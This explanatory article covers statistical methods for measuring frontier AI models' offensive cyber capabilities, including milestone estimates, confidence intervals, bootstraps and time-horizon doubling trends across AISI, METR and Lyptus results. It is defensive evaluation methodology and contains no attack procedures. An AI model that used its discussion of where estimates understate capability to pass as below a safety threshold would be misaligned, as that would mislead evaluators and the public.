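In Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, an early obstacle can hide whether a model has the skills needed later. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished the range, so it had every skill it required. The first checkpoint got stuck in the office-computing part. It may have had the industrial skills too, but it never got far enough to use them.

GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11 of The Last Ones, and AISI can't tell whether it lacked a particular skill or couldn't keep a long plan going. It matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks, which suggests a planning problem, but those tasks may not have tested whatever skill it needed next.

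The reason a model stalls affects what to expect from later models. If it lacks just one skill, a small improvement could let a later model complete several more steps at once. If it loses track of long plans, a later model may get past this point but stall again soon afterwards.

Irregular designed CyScenarioBench, a set of long scenarios, partly to investigate this. It describes three levels of test: a single task, a sequence of steps along one branch of an attack, and a full campaign with several possible routes. A model that can do the separate tasks but not the sequence probably has trouble linking them. Irregular also records how models fail, for example by losing track of earlier information, choosing the wrong branch or not recovering from their own mistakes. It says its measurements of how errors build up over a long run are still coarse.

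Testers can also start a model partway through a task, with the earlier work already done. If it then passes the step where it used to get stuck, it has the skill that step requires. If it still fails, it is more likely to lack that skill. Google DeepMind used such prepared starts in 2024 for a different purpose, to estimate how often a model would complete a whole task.

### Estimating a success rate too small to observe

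If a model completes a task once in a thousand runs, testers will need a thousand runs on average to see one success, which is rarely practical for a long task. If they see only failures in ten runs, they can't tell whether the chance of success is 5% or one in a million. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) proposed two ways around this problem. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) set out the formulas and tested them.

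The milestone method divides a task into stages that a model must complete in order. Testers run each stage separately, starting the model as if it had already completed everything before it, and multiply the success rates:

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of reaching the second milestone from a state in which the first is complete. Phuong and colleagues created these states from human-written solutions. Their full method used Bayesian statistics to combine the stages, but the simple product shows the basic idea.

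Suppose a task has three stages, and testers run each one 100 times. The model succeeds 50 times on the first stage, 20 times on the second and 10 times on the third. The estimated success rate for the whole task is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1%. If the true rate were 1%, testers who ran the whole task 100 times would have a 37% chance of seeing no successes.

The method also gives a less variable estimate. When a task has a true success rate p, the estimate from N whole runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/N, which equals p²(1/p − 1)/N. With N runs of each stage, the variance of the milestone estimate is approximately:

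p² × [(1/p₁ − 1) + (1/p₂ − 1) + … + (1/pₙ − 1)] / N

In the example, the sum in square brackets is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, while 1/p − 1 is 99. The variance is therefore about one-seventh as large, and the typical error falls from about 1 percentage point to 0.4. Højmark and colleagues use this formula to prove that the milestone estimate never has the higher variance. The formula is approximate, but the exact one gives the same conclusion.

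If a model never passes one of the stages, the product is zero, and testers learn little about how far it is from success. For these cases Phuong and colleagues proposed expert best-of-N. Each time the model has to act, it produces N possible continuations. Testers rank these by how probable the model considers them, and a human expert chooses the first one that seems likely to help. If the expert chooses the option in position i, the method multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)):

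P(task) ≈ 1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × 1/(i₂(i₂ + 1)) × … × 1/(iₖ(iₖ + 1))

If an expert chose the first, third and first options over three turns, the model's estimated chance of succeeding alone would be 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2, or about 2%. The idea is that an expert who has to look further down the list is giving the model more help, so the model was less likely to have succeeded without it.

### What happened when researchers checked

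Højmark and colleagues compared both methods with actual success rates on ten tasks that GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o could sometimes complete. The tasks involved programming, logic and calculation, not cyber attacks, and each had two to eight milestones. The researchers chose tasks whose steps depended on one another, which should have favoured the milestone method. They ran each full task and each milestone 100 times. For later milestones, they started the model from its own earlier successes instead of a human solution.

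The complete runs were graded in two ways. Strict grading required the right answer at every milestone, in order, while the other method counted only the final answer. The table shows results for four of the ten tasks and the average across all ten.

| Task | Actual success, final answer only | Actual success, strict grading | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
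| Modify a program twice | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Follow puzzles through folders | 79% | 46% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 58% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Keep doubling a number | 96% | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 58% | 46% | 44% | 3% |

Under strict grading, the milestone estimates were good. The actual success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on only one task. When only the final answer counted, all ten estimates were too low, and the actual rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks. The models had often reached the right answer without passing every milestone in the expected order, as they did in 33 of the 100 runs on the folder puzzles.

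An attacker also cares about the result, not the order of the steps, so the second comparison is more relevant to dangerous capabilities. The milestone method did worst in relative terms on the program task, where its estimate was a thirtieth of the actual rate. That was the only task on which success was rare, and the method is meant for estimating rare successes. One task can't show how large the error would usually be, but an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate when a developer is trying to show that a model is below a threshold. More runs would make testers more confident in the low figure without correcting it.

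Expert best-of-N did much worse. It at least halves the estimate at each turn, even if every option would have worked. On the doubling task, which had eight milestones, the estimate was 0.4%, about what eight halvings would give (1/256). Højmark and colleagues left failed expert-guided runs out of the average, which should have raised the estimates, but the estimates were still too low on every task.

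No simple correction can fix this, because the estimate depends heavily on a task's length. Each trivial step added to an easy task would halve the estimate while barely changing the model's real chance of success. With enough added steps, the easy task would have the same estimate as a very hard one, and no formula could convert that estimate into the right probability for both.

### Whether anyone still uses these methods

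Both methods are now rarely used. The 2026 reports from AISI and Irregular on the most capable models count successes directly, alongside steps or difficulty levels, rather than multiplying success rates for separate stages. Expert best-of-N no longer seems to be used.

One likely reason is that models now finish many long tasks often enough for testers to measure the completion rate directly. Milestones also suit newer tests poorly. AISI reported that on Zero Energy, the two Astra models found attack paths that the designers had not intentionally included. A list of milestones written in advance could easily have left out those paths.

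Theoretical work still uses the milestone method. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what testers can conclude when a model fails every attempt at every milestone. The answer depends on whether a failure erases the attacker's earlier progress. Suppose a task has four milestones and a model has failed ten times at each. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, its chance of completing the whole task stays at or below 1% for up to 169 further attempts, with 97.5% confidence. If it keeps each milestone it has passed, that limit holds for only 10 attempts. An attempt here means one try at one milestone, not a run of the whole task. An intruder who keeps access to a network after a failed step is closer to the second case.

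Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also give an example of how the product of the milestone pass rates can be misleading even when the milestones are correct. Suppose a model would pass both of a task's milestones in 10% of campaigns and fail both in the other 90%. Testing each milestone separately from a fresh start would give a pass rate of 10% for each, and multiplying these would give an estimate of 1% for the whole task, when the true rate is 10%. Testers can rule this out only by assuming that a model is never more likely to pass a milestone in a real campaign than from their prepared start, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign, and the milestone tests can't check that assumption.

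## Estimating how uncertain a score is

Every score in a staged test comes from a limited number of runs on a limited number of tasks. Different runs or different tasks would give a somewhat different score. Testers need to estimate both sources of variation before they can tell an improvement from luck.

### Chance from run to run

The earlier checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs when AISI tested it in April, and the newer one finished it in 6 of 10. Each checkpoint's true success rate is the share of runs it would finish if AISI could repeat the test forever. A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible values for that rate, calculated with a method that should include the true rate in 95% of repeated tests.

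The Wilson interval works well with few runs. If a model succeeds in a share p of n runs, the interval is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. The formula gives intervals of about 11–60% for 3 successes in 10 and 31–83% for 6 in 10, so a true rate of 45% is compatible with either result.

Fisher's exact test compares the two results directly. It takes the total of nine successes in 20 runs as given and asks how often chance would split them at least this unevenly between two equally good checkpoints. The probability that the earlier checkpoint gets exactly k of the nine is:

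C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k) / C(20, 9)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For k = 3 the probability is 15%. Adding the probabilities of the more lopsided splits, and of those at least as lopsided in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.37. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference statistically significant. The newer checkpoint would have had to finish at least 9 of its 10 runs to reach that level against 3 of 10.

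The checkpoints may still differ despite the p-value of 0.37. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found Fisher's test too cautious with small samples and recommended a Bayesian comparison, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely for each model, then updates on the results. Here it gives a probability of about 90% that the newer checkpoint has the higher true success rate. The results suggest an improvement but are too weak to establish one by themselves.

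The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one never finished it. This also suggests that the newer checkpoint is more capable, but if the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, the p-value for this difference alone would be 0.21. If the true rates on The Last Ones were 30% and 60%, AISI would need roughly 40 to 50 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

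### When every run succeeds or fails

Many evaluation reports use a simpler interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. With few runs it can go badly wrong, as some possible results show:

| Result | Simple formula | Wilson | Bayesian, all rates equally likely at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 2–58% | 11–60% | 11–61% |
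| 6 of 10 | 30–90% | 31–83% | 31–83% |
| 12 of 12 | 100–100% | 76–100% | 75–100% |
| 0 of 10 | 0–0% | 0–28% | 0–28% |

The simple formula shows zero uncertainty when an agent passes every run or fails every run, which is common when testers run each task only a few times. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) simulated tests based on their results for AI agents using phone apps. With three runs, the simple 95% interval included the true success rate only 25% of the time, while the Wilson interval did so close to 95% of the time.

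The uncertainty of a perfect record matters more now that the two Astra models have solved AISI's Zero Energy range in every completed run. When all n runs succeed, the lower end of the Wilson interval is n/(n + z²). For 12 successes in 12 runs, the lower end of the 95% interval is 12/15.84, or about 76%. A model with a true success rate of 75% would succeed 12 times in a row about 3% of the time. It would take 73 successes in a row to raise the lower end to 95%.

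After n failures and no successes, the upper limit on the success rate is z²/(n + z²), which is 28% for ten runs. A model that fails ten times on a range could therefore still succeed for an attacker one time in four. To bring the limit below 1%, a developer would need 381 failures in a row.

### Steps in the same run

Ten runs of a 32-step range produce 320 records of whether the model completed a step. Treating them as independent would make the average look much more precise than it is, because a model that gets stuck after step 12 automatically misses the remaining 20.

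The earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint averaged 22 steps, so it completed about 220 of the 320. If the steps were independent, the standard error of the average (the typical size of its chance error) would be 32 × √(0.69 × 0.31/320), or about 0.8 steps.

The correct approach is to treat each run's total as one observation, which leaves only ten. Three of the totals were 32, so the other seven averaged about 17.7. Even if those seven were almost identical, the ten totals would have a standard deviation of 6.9 steps, and the standard error of their average would be 6.9/√10, or about 2.2 steps. The 320 records therefore carry no more information about the average than about 46 independent ones would.

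With so few runs, the 95% margin of error is at least 5 steps either way, which gives a range of roughly 17 to 27 steps. The range would be wider if the unfinished runs had stopped at very different points. Claude Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps is just below this range, but that average also has a margin of error.

Separate runs are independent only if testers restore the target between them. Otherwise, progress left over from one run, as in Sperisen and colleagues' study, can affect the results of later ones.

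### Bands from the lowest run to the highest

The shaded bands on AISI's charts of The Last Ones stretch from the worst run to the best, so they tend to widen as testers add runs. They are easy to mistake for confidence intervals for the average, which tend to narrow with more runs.

For results that follow a bell curve, the typical widths, in standard deviations of a single run, are:

| Number of runs | Lowest to highest run | 95% confidence interval for the average |
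|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 3.5 | 1.1 |

Range results don't follow a bell curve closely, but the pattern is similar. In the April chart, the number of runs behind three models' lines drops from 15 to five at 10 million tokens. This would typically shrink a band by about a third, even though the uncertainty about the average more than doubles.

In AISI's May post, the shading on the step chart runs from the lowest result to the highest, while the shading on the time-horizon chart shows estimated uncertainty, with an inner band for the central 50% and an outer band for the central 95%. A reader who confused the two would misjudge which models really differ. The range from lowest to highest still shows how much a model's results vary, and an attacker who can try repeatedly may care more about the highest result than the average.

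### The choice of tasks

Repeating a test shows how much a model varies on the tasks in it. It can't show how the score would have changed if the designers had written different tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions, and separates the two sources of error:

variance of the score = (V_tasks + V_runs/K)/n

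Here n is the number of tasks and K is the number of runs per task. V_tasks measures how much the model's true success rate differs between tasks, and V_runs measures how much its results vary between runs of the same task. Increasing K shrinks only the V_runs term.

In Miller's worked example, the true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which makes V_tasks 1/12 and V_runs 1/6. Applying those values to a 70-task suite, the size that AISI uses for comparisons over time, gives these standard errors:

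| Tasks | Runs of each task | Total runs | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1 | 70 | 6.0 |
| 70 | 5 | 350 | 4.1 |
| 70 | 10 | 700 | 3.8 |
| 70 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 3.5 |
| 350 | 1 | 350 | 2.7 |

Going from five runs per task to ten doubles the cost of running the test but barely reduces the uncertainty in the score. Spreading the original 350 runs over 350 different tasks would reduce it much more, but someone would have to write another 280 tasks.

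Repeated runs may help even less in practice. In *HiBayES* (2025), Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at AISI examined a general test of AI assistants in which models had ten attempts at each task. On most tasks, a model either always succeeded or always failed. V_runs is then close to zero, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks.

A range such as The Last Ones counts as a single task in this calculation, so the 11–60% interval applies only to the earlier checkpoint's success rate on that network.

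A score's uncertainty should include the choice of tasks when the claim extends beyond the tasks tested. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Its analysis of 22 models for NIST found that intervals for the second are wider, so two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without clear evidence that one is better at that kind of question in general. The narrower interval is therefore enough to claim that a model improved on AISI's suite, but a claim that it got better at hacking needs the wider one.

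### Tasks that resemble one another

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent of one another, but many tests contain groups of related tasks. AgentCyberRange's web track, for example, has 110 flaws in only 15 applications, and a model that can't find its way around one application may miss all the flaws in it. With groups of equal size, the variance grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

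design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of tasks in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. The web track has about seven flaws per application. If ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be about 1.6, and the 110 flaws would provide about as much information as 67 unrelated ones.

Measured values of ρ vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a ρ of about 0.74 for school mathematics problems that were variants of the same template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates. On SWE-bench Verified, which takes its tasks from 12 software projects, ρ was only about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two projects still gave a score only about as precise as 26 tasks chosen at random. Cyber tasks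 could fall anywhere between these cases, so testers should publish results by group as well as in total.

### Resampling tasks and runs

AISI estimates the uncertainty of its time horizons with a hierarchical bootstrap. A bootstrap uses the results that testers already have to imitate repeating the whole evaluation. It is called hierarchical because it resamples the tasks first and then the runs within each task:

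1. Draw a task at random from the suite, put it back, and repeat until there are as many as in the original suite. Some tasks will appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each task drawn, draw from its runs in the same way.
3. Calculate the score from these artificial results. Here the score is the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time.
4. Repeat the first three steps 1,000 times.
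5. Put the 1,000 scores in order. The middle 500 form AISI's inner band and the middle 950 its outer band.

A simpler version, the cluster bootstrap, skips the second step and keeps all the runs from each sampled task. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes the hierarchical version as more conservative because it accounts for variation in both runs and tasks.

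Simulations by D'Oro and colleagues show that the accuracy of a bootstrap interval depends heavily on what it resamples. Their benchmark has 387 phone tasks, each of which can appear with different data, colours and starting screens. Intervals meant to include the true score 95% of the time did so 17% of the time when they resampled only the runs. Resampling the versions of each task as well raised this to 56%, and resampling the tasks too brought it to 95%.

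A bootstrap resamples only the tasks that testers already have. Qiu found that resampling whole groups produced intervals that included the true score 85% of the time with ten mathematics templates at the relevant difficulty levels combined, 53% of the time with two software projects, and never with one. Resampling AISI's two early ranges would likewise reveal very little about a third range. AISI has so few ranges that it doesn't use them to estimate time horizons.

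Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. The widened intervals worked well for average success rates but were still too narrow for the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, so scores of that kind need particular caution.

### The weight of six long tasks

Estimates of long time horizons depend heavily on the six tasks in AISI's narrow suite that take a human expert eight hours or more. All of GPT-5.5's failures on these six tasks were on the same task.

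In a bootstrap, each resample has about a 37% chance of leaving out any particular task. More than a third of the resamples therefore contain no failure by GPT-5.5 on a task of eight hours or more. Those resamples don't show where the model's success rate starts to fall, so the estimated time horizon can go far beyond the 12 hours of the suite's longest task. This helps explain why AISI's uncertainty bands for the best models extend so far upwards.

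Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks, so resampling those results can never produce a failure. But six tasks are a small sample, and it might have failed a seventh. If the six were a random sample of all such tasks, the Wilson interval for the share it can solve would have a lower end of 61%. If it had made five attempts at each task, treating the results as 30 independent successes would wrongly raise that lower end to 89%.

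The bootstrap also treats each task's length as known, but many of AISI's task lengths are estimates, and AISI has only a few human times for the six longest tasks. If experts would take 12 hours on a task that AISI lists as eight hours, resampling the models' runs can't reveal the mistake. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than the bands.

### Ceilings and floors

The near-perfect scores on the long tasks are a ceiling effect, so they can rule out low levels of ability but can't show how high the ability might be.

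Improvements are also harder to detect when scores are near the 100% ceiling. Going from 50% to 75% halves a model's failure rate, and so does going from 98% to 99%. Testers would need about 55 independent runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the first improvement, but about 2,300 to have the same chance of detecting the second. Two models with similar scores near 100% may therefore differ a great deal in how often they fail.

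The same problem occurs at the floor, where models fail almost everything. A test made up only of AISI's expert tasks would have shown no progress before April 2025, however much the models improved. The best suites include some tasks that current models sometimes complete and some that they can't yet complete. As models improve, testers have to add harder tasks to maintain that mix.

### Where the published advice differs

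Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends reporting a standard error with every score and adjusting it when tasks come in groups. On one reading test, the adjusted error was three times the ordinary one. Miller also advises running both models on the same tasks and comparing them task by task. If SE_A and SE_B are the two models' standard errors and r is the correlation between their scores, the standard error of the difference is:

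√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

If two models' scores have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, the difference between them has half the variance it would have if the scores were uncorrelated. Cyber suites can benefit from this with little extra work, because models tend to find many of the same tasks hard. Testers need results for each task to make the comparison, so publishing only two overall averages leaves out useful information.

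Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, and Bowyer and colleagues argue that they therefore understate the error on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations, 95% intervals included the true score only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Adjusting for groups didn't solve the problem. They recommend Wilson intervals for simple success rates and Bayesian methods for more complicated cases.

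How much this objection matters depends on how many tasks or runs are behind the cyber score. For an average over 70 to 100 tasks, the error in Miller's method is probably modest compared with the effect of differences in budget or scaffold. The objection is decisive for scores based on ten runs of a cyber range or on AISI's eight expert tasks.

The two papers also disagree with other work on bootstrapping. Miller considers it unnecessary for most evaluations, and Bowyer and colleagues found that ordinary bootstrap intervals are too narrow in small samples. D'Oro and colleagues reported good results with a bootstrap that followed the structure of a much larger test, but it may not work as well for a time horizon that depends on six long tasks.

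Luettgau and colleagues argue that even Miller's error bars are not enough. They use hierarchical Bayesian models, which estimate the success rates for all tasks, difficulty levels and AI models together. Where a group has little data, the method pulls its estimate towards those of similar groups. It also gives a probability for each possible success rate, which is useful near a threshold. Suppose a company had promised to act once a model's true success rate on The Last Ones passed 50%. If all rates are considered equally likely beforehand, the newer checkpoint's 6 successes in 10 attempts give a 73% chance that its true rate is above 50%, and the earlier checkpoint's 3 in 10 give an 11% chance. The company could decide in advance how high this probability must be for it to act.

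Their rules for comparing two models are less convincing. They treat models as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other, and as different if the intervals don't overlap. But a model that succeeds in 2 of 4 runs has an interval of about 15–85%, so the first rule would treat it as equivalent to almost any well-tested model with a middling score. The second rule can miss a difference that a direct test would detect. The Wilson intervals for 3 of 10 and 9 of 10 successes just overlap, although Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.02.

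Bayesian methods also need a prior, an assumption made before the test about which success rates are likely. Bowyer and colleagues prefer to treat all rates as equally likely, so that the results alone determine the error bars. Luettgau and colleagues think this is often unrealistic and suggest basing the prior on earlier tests. That is reasonable for estimating one model's ability, but risky for judging whether a new model has departed from the trend, because the prior will pull the estimate from a surprising result back towards the older models' rates.

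More recent work supports hierarchical models when data are scarce. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared them with a cluster bootstrap. As the amount of data varied, the bootstrap's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped changed four times as much as the hierarchical models' estimates. AISI's published time horizons still use a hierarchical bootstrap, even though its researchers developed the Bayesian alternative.

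None of these methods accounts for differences between scaffolds unless testers try more than one. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably 22 benchmarks for AI agents ranked models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was at least 0.93 for rankings of model and scaffold combinations, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the models themselves. Adding any number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.1, because the benchmarks covered so few scaffolds. A narrow error bar on a cyber score may therefore apply only to the model with the scaffold tested, and an attacker could use a better one.

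## Turning scores into a rate of growth

A score describes one model at one time, and a percentage can't rise above 100 however much models improve. To measure the pace of progress, researchers usually convert scores into a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a stated probability, such as 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The doubling time is how long it takes the best models' time horizon to double.

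### From human times to a doubling time

METR developed the method for software tasks and published it in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure, which has five steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task while METR times them. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would.
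2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% or 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through that chance.
5. METR plots the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential trend.

The curve in the third step is logistic, which means that it falls in an S shape from nearly 100% on very short tasks to nearly zero on very long ones. If t is the human time and H is the 50% time horizon, the chance of success is:

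P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

The number b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms mean that going from one hour to two has the same effect as going from two to four. Setting the chance to 80% gives the other common horizon:

H₈₀ = H × 2^(−1.39/b)

Take an invented model with a 50% time horizon of two hours and a b of 0.7. The curve predicts these success rates:

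| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

The same model therefore has a two-hour horizon at a 50% success rate and a half-hour horizon at 80%. A reader who sees only "time horizon" in a headline needs to find out which success rate it uses.

For the last step, suppose that D is the doubling time in months and H₀ is the horizon at the start. The horizon m months later is:

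H(m) = H₀ × 2^(m/D)

On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line that rises by 1/D doublings a month, so ordinary regression can estimate its slope. Suppose four models come out six months apart, with horizons of 10, 20, 60 and 120 minutes. The best-fitting line rises by 0.206 doublings a month, which gives a doubling time of about 4.9 months.

If the horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) in a year. A doubling time of 8 months therefore means about 2.8-fold growth a year, and one of 4.7 months means about 5.9-fold. Over two years, the first rate gives 8-fold growth and the second about 34-fold.

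METR chose an exponential because it fitted the results of models released from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejected a curve that levels off because it had seen no sign of growth slowing, and because the early part of such a curve looks like an exponential. The close fit is a good reason to describe past growth with a doubling time, but it doesn't establish that the growth will continue. AISI likewise calls its exponential an imperfect model and says it is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

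### What a time horizon means

A two-hour time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model works alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks whose length is close to its 50% horizon. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The kind of task evidently matters a great deal, as well as its length.

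For a task to count as long, its parts also have to depend on one another. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work.

AISI states one of its results with all the necessary conditions. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, as long as the tasks resemble those in AISI's narrow suite.

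### The first cyber estimates

In mid-2025, Sean Peters, who later founded Lyptus Research, applied METR's method to offensive cyber capability in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025). He called the work a rough research note and said he did it mainly to learn. The study combined five sets of tasks, with human completion times ranging from half a second to 25 hours. About two-thirds of the 552 tasks were short exercises in writing computer commands, and the rest were CTFs.

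Peters ran nine models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), once on each task, and used seven of them to fit the trend. The doubling time was about five months, and the best models had a 50% time horizon of about six minutes. The small model o4-mini, which was not used in the fit, scored slightly higher than the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters attributed the difference to chance.

The line fitted the points closely, with an R² of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect fit), but the early points are doubtful. If the horizon was six minutes in June 2025 and had doubled every five months, GPT-2's horizon in November 2019 would have been about 0.03 seconds. Every task in the study was much longer than that. Peters also assumed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 would fail every CTF. That is plausible, but it means that only the short exercises measured how much the two models differed.

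In November 2025, Peters and Jack Payne set out plans for a better study, with several runs per task, time estimates from a security professional, and tasks based on flaws in real software. This led to the Lyptus study of 2026, for which ten professionals helped calibrate the human times. According to 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*, the study drew on seven benchmarks, including the five from the first study, and covered models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6.

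The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a study that used 291 tasks. The study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. With a budget of two million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 had 50% time horizons of a little over three hours.

Lyptus' long-run doubling time is almost twice that of the earlier study, even though both begin with GPT-2. Much of the difference must come from the starting point, because Lyptus put GPT-2's horizon at 30 seconds, about a thousand times the value implied by the earlier trend. Human times for tasks of a few seconds are hard to measure precisely and have little to do with breaking into networks. The estimated doubling time since 2024 is more useful because it doesn't depend on GPT-2's horizon.

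It would also be a mistake to calculate a growth rate across the two studies, because much of the increase between them probably came from different tasks, human times and budgets. The best horizon was six minutes in the first study and 3.2 hours in the second, for models released about eight months apart, which would imply a doubling time of only 1.6 months.

### AISI's estimates

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. By February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. AISI published both figures in May, by which time Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded both trends.

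An estimate that changes this much after three months may be imprecise. AISI describes the change as an acceleration, and it may well have been one, but a trend fitted to only a few models can also move a lot when new results arrive.

AISI checked the February estimate by leaving out each model in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model was responsible for the result. The true uncertainty is wider than this range, because leaving out a model can't reveal an error that affects all the models, such as a wrong human time for a long task. Over two years, even this range implies anywhere from 28-fold to 58-fold growth.

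### The comparison with software

METR's software series is a useful comparison because it uses a separate task suite. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) moved to a larger suite and found the same long-run doubling time as with the old suite, 196 days. METR hadn't rerun the models from before 2023, so the two versions of the trend share their earliest points and were bound to agree to some extent.

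Growth has been faster recently. Using METR's results since late 2024, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Series | Period | Horizon | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, cyber | 2019 to mid-2025 | 50% | About 5 months | 5.3-fold |
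| Lyptus, cyber | 2019 to early 2026 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus, cyber | 2024 to early 2026 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| AISI, cyber | November 2025 estimate | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, cyber | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| METR, software | From 2019 | 50% | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| METR's data, as analysed by AISI | From late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

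The estimates that start in 2024 agree fairly well, at roughly four to six months. They are not fully independent, because they use the same method and many of the same models, and METR's suite includes some cybersecurity tasks. But the tasks and testers differ, so an odd feature of one suite is unlikely to explain all three results.

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that requires judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new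 AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

Most of the cyber tests have an automatic check, such as a hidden flag, so a time horizon measured on them could overstate what a model can do in an attack where it has to choose a target or decide whether an unclear result is worth pursuing.

### Whether the human times are right

Critics of cyber time horizons often point out that many of the human times are estimates. Outside Cybench, Peters, a software engineer, estimated nearly all of them, mostly with help from an AI model. He relied more on that help as the tasks became longer. AISI also uses experts' estimates for many of its tasks.

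Errors in the listed task times affect the growth rate only if the proportional error changes with task length. If every listed time is twice the true one, every model's measured horizon is also twice its true value, and the doubling time stays the same. But suppose the measured horizon rose from 10 minutes to 10 hours in 30 months, a doubling time of 5.1 months. If the listed times were correct for the 10-minute tasks but the 10-hour tasks really took five hours, the true doubling time would be 6.1 months.

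AISI replies that human times, though imperfect, are a more objective measure of difficulty than the alternatives. That is reasonable, and using ten professionals, as Lyptus did, was a clear improvement on relying on one engineer's estimates. Timing more people on the long tasks would be a better test, but it is expensive because each attempt takes a day or more of an expert's work.

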